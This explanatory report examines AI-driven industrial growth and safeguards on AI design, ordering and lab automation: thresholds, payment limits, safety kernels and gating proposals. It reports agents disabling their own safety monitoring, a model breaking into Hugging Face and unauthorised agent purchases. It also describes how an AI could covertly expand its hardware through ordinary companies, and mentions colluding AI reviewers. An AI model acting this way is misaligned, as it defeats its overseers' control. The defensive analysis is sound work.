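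Binder first treats labour as free, then adds industries for robots and computing, at $30,000 for each robot body. A robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would repay its cost in six weeks. He also allows for costlier mining and for delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Output would then double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, or in nine months if they never stopped. In Binder's example where people consume part of the output, these times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

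All of this is based on 2017 production methods. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates that output could double in four to eight months if industry adopted methods better suited to rapid growth.

None of these figures describes the first few years, when the economy would have few robots and the wrong mix of factories. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a steady share of the ordinary economy's output. If *s* is that share and *k* is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, total output first doubles after

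(1 / *g*) × ln(1 + *gk* / *s*) years.

For example, with *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 2, the first doubling takes about 5.4 years if investors put in 5% of the economy's output each year, and 3.2 years if they put in 20%. The next doublings come faster because the automated sector is large by then. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

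### Objections to annual doubling

Binder's result assumes that AI and robots can do every job in production, which he says current systems are not close to doing. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. The calculation is useful because many people assume that the need for factories and raw materials would alone prevent such growth, and Binder gives good reasons to doubt that. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek review economic models and also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

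Some economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". If a product needs 20 tasks and machines do 19 of them at almost no cost, the remaining task still limits output. Binder replies that the people freed from the other 19 tasks could all move to the last one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

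The reply works for tasks most people can learn, but it is much less convincing for calibrating a lithography machine, because a million former drivers and accountants can't quickly learn to do that. Training some of them could raise the limit over time, so the outcome depends on how long training takes compared with a doubling time of about a year.

Chips are the most disputed bottleneck. A reader commenting on Binder's first article argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be very difficult, whatever happened in other industries. Binder answered that chips would be only a small part of the equipment the economy needs. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If matching a human brain takes as much computing as he assumes, that server could replace about 130 workers.

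That last assumption is very uncertain, since plausible estimates of a brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If the work took 100 times as much computing, each server would replace only one or two workers, and an automated economy would need a vast number of chips. Binder tested a case with ten times as much computing and robots that cost ten times as much. Output still doubled in a little over two years, but this assumes the chip industry can expand as easily as its costs suggest.

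The tables can't settle this because they record money, and EUV machines are a tiny part of the economy by value. An industry that looks cheap to expand may contain one supplier that can't expand quickly at any price. Binder accepts that his method could miss a bottleneck within a larger industry. His calculation also ignores trade, so it treats American imports as if American industry could make them. That is a large assumption for EUV machines, which ASML makes in the Netherlands.

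Other critics ask who would buy all the output. A growing automated economy doesn't need many consumers, because most of what it makes is equipment for itself, but its owners would need a reason to keep building. Binder points to competition between companies and between countries as that reason. A government could limit the growth by law, though he thinks it would face strong pressure to allow it if its rivals did.

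### Would an AI need full closure if it could hire people?

An AI system that can pay or persuade people to help doesn't need robots that can do every step of reproducing its hardware. Human industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, and Freitas and Zachary note that a factory with people living in it could also reproduce itself. The RepRap project deliberately relied on people to assemble copies of its 3D printer, which they do because the printer can also make things they want. Jones and colleagues compare the printer to clover, which depends on bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar.

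AI hardware already multiplies in a similar way. AI services earn money, companies spend it on more chips and data centres, and people do nearly all of the physical work. No AI system needs to plan this. Forethought's first stage would speed up this growth without any advance in robotics, since people would still do the skilled manual work.

Full closure matters for a different reason. As long as people do some of the essential work, they can slow or stop the growth by refusing to do it. Once machines can do all of it, refusing has no effect unless people also control the machines. Binder raises a similar worry about governments, which have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers.

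A supplier's refusal to sell has more effect when the buyer has few alternatives. If one machine shop turns down an order for brackets, the buyer can go to another, but no other company could quickly replace ASML if it stopped delivering EUV machines. In the robot example, the people who control the last 2 kg of parts have more power over growth than those who make the other 98 kg, but only if those parts have few suppliers and the suppliers know what the parts are used for.

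An AI system acting against its owner's wishes could hide a small expansion of its hardware more easily than a large one. It could rent servers or buy finished computers through an ordinary company, and the workers who installed them would have no reason to be suspicious. It wouldn't need a chip factory for this, so the difficulty of building one is little protection against the first few thousand computers. A new chip plant costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and needs permits, power lines and equipment from companies that know their customers well. People would have plenty of time to notice the plant, but they might not want to stop it if it looked like a profitable business.

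## What safeguards do AI developers place on design and ordering?

AI developers guard most closely against a few catastrophic uses of their models, above all biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's safety frameworks set no threshold for fabrication in general, robotics, or AI systems that build their own hardware. In ordinary engineering work, the main safeguards are the model's trained refusals, the limits an owner puts on an agent, and the software that controls the equipment.

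### What a model should refuse to design

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies cover both designing and ordering weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from using its models to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional, chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy bans designing, producing or illegally acquiring weapons.

Developers train their models to refuse requests that break these rules. This works best when the user names the weapon. If the user asks only for a bracket or a timer circuit, the model has little more evidence of the part's purpose than a machine shop would. An agent that runs a whole project can more easily recognize a weapon, because it handles the specification, drawings and parts list together.

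BenchCAD and similar design benchmarks score whether a model draws the right part, so a model gets no credit for refusing to draw a dangerous one.

Developers can also build checks into the tools that a model uses. ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry software, compares requested compounds with lists of controlled chemicals and weapon ingredients before it plans how to make them. It can also block compounds likely to explode, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper by researchers in China on safety in automated laboratories. A convincing story from the user doesn't change the result. But the method needs an official list, and none exists for machine parts.

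### Thresholds in OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for a model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

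The Critical biological threshold comes closest to a rule on fabrication. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if people can connect it to equipment and it can then complete "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat without human intervention. The second condition describes something close to a closed loop, but a model that could do the same for guns or drones wouldn't reach any threshold.

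OpenAI's criteria explain the gap. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if people couldn't have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A printed gun fails at least two of these tests, since it kills far fewer people and hobbyists were printing guns well before 2021. OpenAI deliberately chose strict criteria to concentrate on the worst risks.

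OpenAI lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among five research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. Replication was part of a tracked category called model autonomy until April 2025, but OpenAI judged that its account of how the harm would happen wasn't mature enough to keep it there. The definition covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, combined with illegal acts that add up to severe harm. It doesn't mention hardware. An AI system that expanded by lawfully buying computers through an ordinary company might not meet this definition.

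OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, sets a lower bar for harm, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In the newer framework, the highest weapons tier includes the example of a model that carries out every stage from design and acquisition to production and deployment, so it explicitly covers obtaining materials. The highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

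Applied to cases like those in earlier sections, the two documents give these results:

| Case | Does an OpenAI threshold cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system runs equipment and makes a biological weapon without people | Yes | Both documents describe this ability |
| A user gets help with a printed gun part | No | The expected harm is far too small |
| An agent buys 500 lamp boards without permission | No | The loss is small and the owner can recover from it |
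| Robots build more robots | No | Neither document has a threshold for robotics |
| An AI system acquires computers while people try to stop it | Yes, in an exploratory tier | The loss-of-control tier gives this example |
| An AI-run company lawfully buys more computers, and nobody objects | Probably not | There is no crime and nobody is trying to stop it |

For nuclear weapons, OpenAI relies partly on outside controls, which in effect means counting on the sellers of restricted inputs. It points out that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary information is classified.

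The thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and GPT-6 Astra appeared to be near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release in September, confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold and reported stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. A new framework could add a test for hardware, such as whether a model can turn a request into a working device through outside suppliers without anyone approving the steps. OpenAI's existing device test already covers part of this.

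### Limits on what an agent can buy

These frameworks do not cover unauthorised purchases because the harm is too small, so the product's designers and the agent's owner are responsible for preventing them.

Developers build some safeguards into the model through training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask the user before buying anything. More recently, OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions, according to the technology site Sify. Astra was also much better at resisting prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document mislead an agent. This resistance matters as much as the agent's own judgement when it shops on unfamiliar websites.

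A model with a lower error rate can still make many mistakes if it handles enough tasks. Suppose an older model makes an unauthorised purchase in one task out of 1,000, and a newer one does so in one out of 5,000. A company that gives the newer model 50,000 tasks a month should still expect about ten unauthorised purchases a month.

An agent may also misunderstand what its owner has allowed. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had disclosed two such cases in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These cases are good evidence that permissions need to be enforced outside the model, in software or accounts that the agent can't change.

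For the lamp, the owner could give the agent a payment card that works with only one supplier and has an $80 limit. The bank would enforce the limit, so the agent couldn't exceed it by misreading an instruction. The limit should apply to total spending, not only to each order, because an agent limited to $50 per order could spend $1,000 by placing 20 orders.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, builds such limits into the payment. The owner signs a digital mandate that either approves a particular basket of goods or sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent will make later. The seller and the payment company can check the signature. This protects an owner from an agent's mistakes but does not prevent misuse by the owner.

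The JLCPCB connector and the Agent Fabrication Network also have cautious defaults, because an agent can't spend money through either until its owner acts. This is safer than relying on the owner to find and disable a setting that allows spending.

The owner can restrict the agent's credentials, the keys that give it access to an account, even further. An agent designing a lamp may need dozens of quotes but only one or two orders, so the owner could let it upload files and request prices but require separate permission to place orders. Each approval should then cover exact files, a quantity, a supplier and a delivery address, and the agent should have to ask again if it changes any of these.

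Too many approval requests can make human review less careful. *Safe-SDL* warns that people become less vigilant when a system floods them with information, and that their approval can become a formality. It describes a better approach in Osprey, a system for AI agents that operate scientific equipment. Before an Osprey agent touches any hardware, a person reviews the whole plan, including the order of the steps, the resources it needs and a safety assessment. Similarly, a purchasing agent could submit one clear summary of an order for approval instead of ten separate requests.

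Logs and monitoring help after the agent has started. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection, from isolated computer environments during research to close monitoring when employees use a model. The monitoring that OpenAI announced in August checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reported that it adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had applied it since 7 August to all of Astra's work with tools, while the model was still unreleased. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

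A half-hour delay still leaves time to cancel most orders for circuit boards, but it is far too long for a heater or a robot arm, so those need limits that act immediately.

### Permitted conditions for a laboratory

An AI system can write a command that is valid code but physically dangerous. *Safe-SDL* calls this the "syntax-to-safety gap" and proposes closing it with a safety kernel, a small, trusted program between the AI planner and the machines. The planner can suggest any action, but the machines carry it out only if the kernel authorises it.

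The kernel's main reference is a list of permitted operating conditions, or operational design domain, a term that comes from self-driving cars. Let *x* stand for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, volumes and the positions of its robots. Each condition is a function that must not rise above zero:

*c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0.

For a vessel that can safely hold 50 ml and must stay at or below 80 °C, the conditions are

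*V* − 50 ≤ 0 and *T* − 80 ≤ 0.

If the vessel already holds 35 ml and the AI system tries to add 20 ml, the first expression becomes 55 − 50 = 5, so the kernel rejects the command. Because 20 ml is acceptable on its own, the kernel can catch the error only by keeping track of the 35 ml, which a language model might fail to do.

Every action goes through six steps:

1. The AI system requests a change, and a log records the request and the reasoning behind it.
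2. The software reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and takes sensor readings.
3. A simulation runs the whole change, including the states in between.
4. The kernel compares the simulation with the permitted conditions.
5. The machines carry out the action while sensors watch, and stop if the results depart too far from the simulation.
6. The software confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state and releases the equipment.

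In the paper's main example, an AI planner proposes finishing a reaction quickly by adding all of the catalyst, the substance that speeds it up, in one dose. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle. The kernel rejects the command and returns an instruction to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

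Slower addition gives the cooling system more time to remove the heat. Suppose a reaction releases 600 kilojoules in total and the cooling system can remove 25 kilojoules a minute. If the reaction finishes in two minutes, it releases 300 kilojoules a minute, 12 times what the system can remove. If it lasts 30 minutes, it releases an average of 20 kilojoules a minute, which the system can handle.

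The simulation in step 3 had to cover the whole reaction to detect this. A check of only the starting and final temperatures could have passed the single dose, since the mixture might begin and end at room temperature.

### A controller that slows things down

*Safe-SDL* adds a faster layer for when the machines are running. A control barrier function, a method from control engineering, measures how far the laboratory is from a limit and restricts how quickly it may approach. For the 80 °C vessel, let *h* = 80 − *T*. The controller then enforces

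d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a constant that the engineers choose. Since *h* falls when the temperature rises, this means that the temperature may rise no faster than γ(80 − *T*). With γ = 0.1 per minute:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|
| 60 °C | 2 °C a minute |
| 70 °C | 1 °C a minute |
| 78 °C | 0.2 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | None |

If the AI system requests 5 °C a minute when the vessel is at 60 °C, the controller allows only 2 °C a minute. It changes unsafe commands only as much as the rule requires and leaves safe ones unchanged. The paper recommends running this layer on separate hardware with verified software, so that it keeps working even if every layer above it fails.

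The guarantee holds only when the controls are strong enough. Turning off a heater does little to cool a reaction that produces its own heat, so the catalyst dose needed a check before it was added.

Most of this is a proposal. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention and links it to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but it leaves the results of real deployments to a future version. The mathematics is well established in robotics, but it is still unclear how well the whole arrangement works with an AI planner and reactive chemicals.

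The paper's standard for giving a laboratory more freedom also looks too easy. It suggests that a system under continuous human supervision could move to working alone within set limits after an incident-free record of, typically, hundreds of operations. If 1% of operations caused an incident, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A run of 300 operations without an incident is good evidence that the incident rate is below about 1%. But it is almost no evidence about the risk of an explosion that would happen once in 10,000 operations, which is the kind of accident that matters most.

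### What Google tested with dye and water

Google has built and tested a similar check. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, software that keeps a detailed virtual copy of a laboratory's equipment and contents. Before an agent's commands reach the robots, VERID runs them on a clone of this copy to check for collisions, empty wells, overflowing containers, lids in the way and forbidden combinations of chemicals.

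In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then revised its plan, mixing with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and sampling with four at a time.

The same experiment involved a volume limit. Each trough held 15.7 ml, and the plan called for 12 ml of dye at a set strength. That left room to dilute the dye by a factor of only

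15.7 / 12 ≈ 1.3,

and the strength of the original dye was more uncertain than that. Adding water until the strength was right could have overfilled the trough. The agent chose to add some liquid, measure the strength, remove part of the mixture and then dilute the rest.

Another test revealed errors that the simulation can't catch. An agent had to dilute dye to half its strength 11 times in a row. The first protocol pipetted at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected and some tips pressed against the plastic. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. These errors compound. Eleven perfect steps would dilute the dye by a factor of 2,048, but 11 steps at 1.45 would dilute it by a factor of only about 60. If the dye were a drug, the last well would hold roughly 34 times the intended dose.

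VERID had approved the protocol because its simulation counts volumes and doesn't model how liquids mix. The agent noticed the bad results and suspected poor mixing, and a person found the full cause on video. After the agent revised the protocol, each step diluted the dye by an average factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

These tests show that a simulation can stop impossible or clumsy commands on real equipment. Delley and colleagues used only coloured water, which made the experiments cheap and quick but means they provide no evidence about fires, toxic gases or infectious material.

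### Can models recognise laboratory hazards?

A kernel is more important if AI planners do not reliably notice danger themselves. LabSafety Bench uses questions and scenarios to test whether language models can spot hazards, judge procedures and choose the right response to an emergency. According to *Safe-SDL*, models frequently failed to identify hazards in complex scenarios.

Those results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may well do better, but Astra was among those that followed an unsafe instruction when the Toronto and Amsterdam researchers tested models on real robots. Written questions may also overstate a model's ability to spot hazards, because a question about hazards makes it obvious that there is one to find. In real work, the danger might be one line in a protocol of several hundred, with nothing to draw attention to it.

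*Safe-SDL* also lists accidents during real work, including overheating under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, and mix-ups that brought incompatible materials together. In one case, an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The system had misidentified what was in the vessel, so more knowledge of hazards wouldn't have helped. The remedy was a second instrument that measured a different property.

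### Safe to make, but for what?

Safety limits prevent accidents, while purpose checks are reviews of why someone is making something. An 80 °C limit protects the laboratory whether the vessel contains a medicine or a poison, but it doesn't block a poison made at 40 °C. A respected chemist's medicine might pass a purpose check even if the reaction would overheat.

Laboratories have made more progress on safety limits than on screening for intent, because limits on temperature, volume and distance are easier to define and sensors can measure them. Suppliers and laboratories can rarely tell what a customer intends, and software that screens whole protocols for their purpose is still unproven.

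*Safe-SDL* proposes a partial substitute, a kernel that would accept only materials on an approved list and would block the synthesis of legally controlled compounds. These rules would still apply if a user had tricked the AI model into ignoring its training. However, they don't check what the materials are for, so a harmful project that used only approved materials could pass.

*Safe-SDL* assigns maintenance of the list to the laboratory's own safety engineers and compliance officers. That works well against a careless agent or a dishonest employee, but not against owners who intend harm.

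## How could access to fabrication be gated, and would it work?

Most proposals for gating fabrication give an outside party part of the decision, in order to restrain owners as well as agents. Few are in use, and none would deal with all the ways AI-directed fabrication could go wrong.

Three cases show how they differ: a malicious customer who has an agent order something harmful, an honest customer whose agent orders five hundred lamp boards instead of one, and an AI system that tries to get machines and computers for itself.

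### An agent with a named owner

A supplier that receives an order from an agent needs to know who owns the agent and what the owner has allowed. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this is harder than checking a person, who can't be copied and can prove their identity with a body, a device or a secret, because an agent has no body and its owner can run a thousand copies at once. The paper surveys credentials that tie each agent to a person or organisation, and a registry that would record each agent's owner.

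*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a credential should contain. For the lamp, it might hold:

- the owner's name
- the task, which is to build one prototype lamp
- the permitted actions, such as requesting quotes and ordering from two particular suppliers
- a budget of $80
- an expiry date.

If the agent hands some of the work to a second agent, it can pass on only permissions it already has. For example, it could let the second agent collect quotes but not buy anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that organisations should recheck an agent when the model behind it changes.

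A fast agent can exceed its budget if the spending check is badly designed. Suppose two $50 orders arrive at once, and the software checks each against an $80 limit before recording the other. Both pass, and the owner pays $100. The system in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the money for an order before issuing a single-use credential, so the other order fails because only $30 is left.

Payment companies have built parts of this. Visa has a protocol that lets a shop confirm an agent's identity, and OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST has begun work on agent identity. For laboratories, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) makes agent identity across institutions a goal for the second year of a two-year roadmap,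 which would be about mid-2028.

Credentials would help honest customers most. If the permission covers one board, the supplier's software can reject an order for five hundred, however the agent interpreted its permission. But a credential doesn't show how well an agent behaves within its permissions, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats reliability as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. A malicious customer can also give an agent a valid credential for a harmful order. Investigators would then have a name to start from, but the supplier might already have shipped the goods.

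Agents can also avoid identification by logging in with their owner's password, which makes them look like ordinary customers to the supplier. Strict rules for declared agents would encourage owners to allow this. A supplier could remove the incentive by requiring a responsible person's name on every order above a certain level of risk, whether a human or an agent placed it.

### One approval or twenty

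Human approval is already common in automated laboratories, but designers disagree about how often to ask for it. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that can look things up freely but needs the user's approval for every operation that changes something. The rule is easy to understand, but repeated approvals become tiring when an experiment has many steps.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which a researcher approved an AI agent's work once, before it began. The agent searched for the best chemical to turn a starting material into a dye, choosing which of 28 small reactions to run through an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The researcher approved the goal, the method, the sample volume, the number of runs and the wells the agent could use. The researcher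 also had to switch on the agent's permission to act, and could stop everything at any time.

The agent couldn't command the instrument directly. Software checked each request against the approved limits, the approved methods and the state of the instrument. The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one to run a sample before the researcher had switched on permission. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Under the stricter design, somebody would have had to answer at least 13 requests in that time.

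The experiment also showed that the interface had no way to amend an approved plan. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 runs to 30. The change went straight into the stored record, outside the approval process. It did no harm because the researcher wanted it, but anyone with access to that record could have raised the limit. A purchasing system therefore needs a quick, logged way to amend an order, or people will bypass the approval process.

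Reviewers may still grow careless as requests pile up, so Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggest that software settle the minor cases. Some invented numbers show when this would help. Suppose a reviewer with 200 requests a day notices 30% of the bad ones, while a reviewer with five a day notices 90%. If software picks out the five most doubtful requests, and these include 80% of the bad ones, the reviewer catches

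0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Although the filter misses some bad requests, it more than doubles the number caught. It would reduce that number only if it passed on fewer than a third of the bad requests.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that an agent's freedom to act without human review should match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should grow only as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates. King would also consider the scale of the work and the agent's access to physical equipment. Under this rule, an agent could order a board if its owner could still cancel the order the next day, but would have to ask before starting a reaction that can't be stopped.

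Who approves an order matters as much as when they approve it. Since a malicious owner would approve a harmful order, risky orders need a second approver at the supplier or the customer's institution. An AI system building up its own equipment could get servers approved one at a time, with each purchase looking reasonable on its own, so approvers would need to see the running total.

### Managed access and a laboratory consortium

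Managed access means giving users different capabilities according to their verified identity, purpose and risk. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier version for biological AI tools, modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow. It argues that keyword filters and output checks are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do.

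Tomašev and colleagues would offer AI systems for sensitive research only through monitored online services. Trusted universities and government bodies would get access after strict identity checks and lose it immediately if they misused it. The paper acknowledges that such restrictions concentrate power and that open access might help people find defences sooner, but argues that for some risks, especially biological ones, openness may help attackers more than defenders. That argument doesn't apply to ordinary objects such as brackets and lamps, so a sensible scheme would restrict a few capabilities and leave most fabrication open. It would also need a way to give access to capable amateurs who have no institution to vouch for them.

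According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, RAND's researchers proposed customer screening for cloud laboratories and a security consortium modelled on the one that DNA synthesis companies formed. Members could agree on minimum checks and warn each other about customers they had turned away. The roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues makes better screening between digital design and physical work a first-year goal, for about mid-2027.

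*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate allies. The industry's small size is also a reason to start now, because two or three companies could easily agree on common rules that newcomers could then adopt. Newcomers may need ready-made rules, because Brockmann and colleagues find that biotechnology start-ups often have small staffs and no established compliance procedures.

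These customer checks work best against strangers. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that the current limited screening would deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions. A consortium has no authority over laboratories that don't join. King argues that national rules alone won't be enough when laboratories serve customers in other countries.

### Comparing everybody's orders

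*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes central screening to catch dangerous DNA sequences split across several orders. Every US order for more than 50 nucleotides of DNA would be screened, whoever paid for it. A government system would use AI to check whether an ordered piece fits into a longer dangerous sequence, and would then search other orders for the missing pieces. The report recommends that Congress require the screening, but the government system doesn't exist yet.

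The report wants to catch pieces ordered by seemingly unrelated customers, which is much harder than reviewing one customer's orders. If 10,000 customers order in a month, the number of possible pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million.

If one pair in a million looks suspicious by chance, investigators would get 50 false alarms a month from pairs alone, and comparing groups of three or four customers would add many more. The system would need other clues, such as a shared delivery address, to decide which customers to compare.

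A central database would also hold trade secrets, which suppliers could protect by sharing warnings instead of designs. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) cites existing models, including centres where companies in an industry share information about threats, and an American programme that pools aviation safety data. It leaves open whether the government or a partnership with industry should run such a service. But to find pieces that no supplier has flagged, the service would need some information about every order. Suppliers might send coded fingerprints of short stretches of DNA instead of readable sequences, though altered sequences would be harder to match.

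For machined parts, a centre could pool customers' names and order quantities, which might show that one little-known company had bought motors, controllers and machine tools from 40 suppliers. This is one of the few ways to notice an AI system assembling its own factory. The Belfer proposal covers only DNA, so somebody would have to design a centre for machined parts separately.

### Licences for laboratory machines

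The Belfer Center also recommends federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. A buyer would have to prove their identity and get approval before the purchase, then register as the owner and report any later transfer. The licences would cover DNA synthesis machines, gene-editing platforms, advanced cell-analysis systems and bioreactors, which are vessels for growing cells. Exporters already need licences to send some of this equipment to many countries, but buying and owning it within the United States is largely uncontrolled. The proposal would reuse the export definitions, so regulators wouldn't have to write a list from scratch.

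The transfer reports cover second-hand sales, which a check on new machines would miss. Registration would also show if one owner was collecting an unusual number of machines. But, as with machine tools, a customer without a licence could still pay to have work done on somebody else's machine. Bioreactors also have many ordinary uses, so a broad definition could put routine laboratory purchases through an approval process meant for rare ones.

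If laboratories and suppliers become stricter, some work will move to machines that people own. Tomašev and colleagues propose putting a security chip in the controllers of desktop DNA printers and small chemical synthesisers, so that the machines run a job only with signed permission from a certified source. US policy will require something similar of new benchtop DNA synthesisers. Unlike a one-off licence, this system requires permission for each job, but an outage at the certifying service could stop legitimate work.

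### An AI reviewer for every request

People can't read every protocol, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that a separate AI system review them. When an agent sends a DNA sequence to a cloud laboratory, this system would predict the shape of the resulting molecule and estimate whether it could harm people. If the predicted risk were too high, an automated contract would cancel the request and call in people at the institution.

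The paper acknowledges that someone could keep adjusting a dangerous design until the AI reviewer passed it, and recommends using several reviewers and updating them often. AI review also depends on predicting what a new sequence will do, which Wittmann and colleagues considered too unreliable for screening. For now, an AI reviewer is probably more useful for checking a whole order for mismatches, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the materials.

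The reviewer should also differ from the model that wrote the request. Suppose the customer's model fails to refuse 10% of dangerous requests, and the reviewer misses 10% of those it sees. If their errors are unrelated,

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of dangerous requests get through both. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Two models from different companies may still share some mistakes because they learned from similar data. To stop AI systems colluding when they check each other's scientific results, Tomašev and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and hiding whose work they are judging. A laboratory could do the same with its reviewers.

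To catch an agent that orders too much, the reviewer would also need the owner's original instruction.

### Reporting on factories that build factories

An industry that makes more and more of its own equipment could pass all of these checks. Tomašev and colleagues address a related danger, AI agents that do research to improve AI. They would keep such agents in isolated computer environments, without web access or the ability to obtain more computing power. This could stop an agent from expanding secretly, but it could not stop a company that wants its AI-run factories to grow.

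A reporting duty for such factories might cover how many machines they make, what share of their own parts they produce (their closure) and which jobs still need people. The timing of the reports would be important. If output doubles every *d* months and reports arrive every *T* months, output grows between reports by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

In Binder's faster estimates, output doubles every four to eight months. At that rate, output would grow 2.8 to 8 times between annual reports, but 1.3 to 1.7 times between quarterly reports, which would leave regulators more time to respond.

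A government could go further and require these factories to keep buying one essential part from an independent supplier. The supplier could then halt the growth by stopping deliveries. Companies would object to the cost, and a country that imposed the rule alone would fear falling behind, so the rule would probably need an agreement between the main manufacturing countries.

### How the proposals compare

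| Proposal and status | Malicious customer | Agent that exceeds instructions | AI system seeking its own production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity: partly in use for payments | Leaves a record but rarely stops the order | Strong, if the supplier checks the permission | Weak, if a company vouches for the agent |
| Human approval: in use in some laboratories | Works only if someone besides the customer approves | Strong, while reviewers stay attentive | Weak, unless approvers see the running total |
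| Managed access: proposed by Feldman and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues | Good against strangers, poor against insiders | Limits the possible damage | Protects only the restricted tools |
| Laboratory consortium: proposed by RAND | Makes it harder to try one laboratory after another | Little help | Little help |
| Pooled DNA screening: proposed by the Belfer Center | Good for known sequences | Little help | None, unless extended to machines and parts |
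| Equipment licences: proposed by the Belfer Center | Stops some purchases but not hired work | Stops an unapproved purchase of a listed machine | Shows who owns many listed machines |
| AI reviewer: proposed by Tomašev and colleagues | Catches some disguised requests | Good, if it has the owner's instructions | Weak, if it sees one request at a time |
| Factory reporting: an outline only | No help | No help | Good, if reports are frequent and honest |

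### A lamp tube in a tiered scheme

Several of these checks could work in tiers, each passing only doubtful orders to the next. Suppose the lamp's agent orders two hollow steel arms, threaded at one end, for $40. The tubes are harmless, but similar ones could be used in a weapon. All the figures here are invented because good data on the cost of such schemes is hard to find.

| Tier | Who checks | What they check | Share of orders | Added delay | Cost per check |
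|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's software | Permission, budget, customer's name, restricted items | 100% | Seconds | $0.01 |
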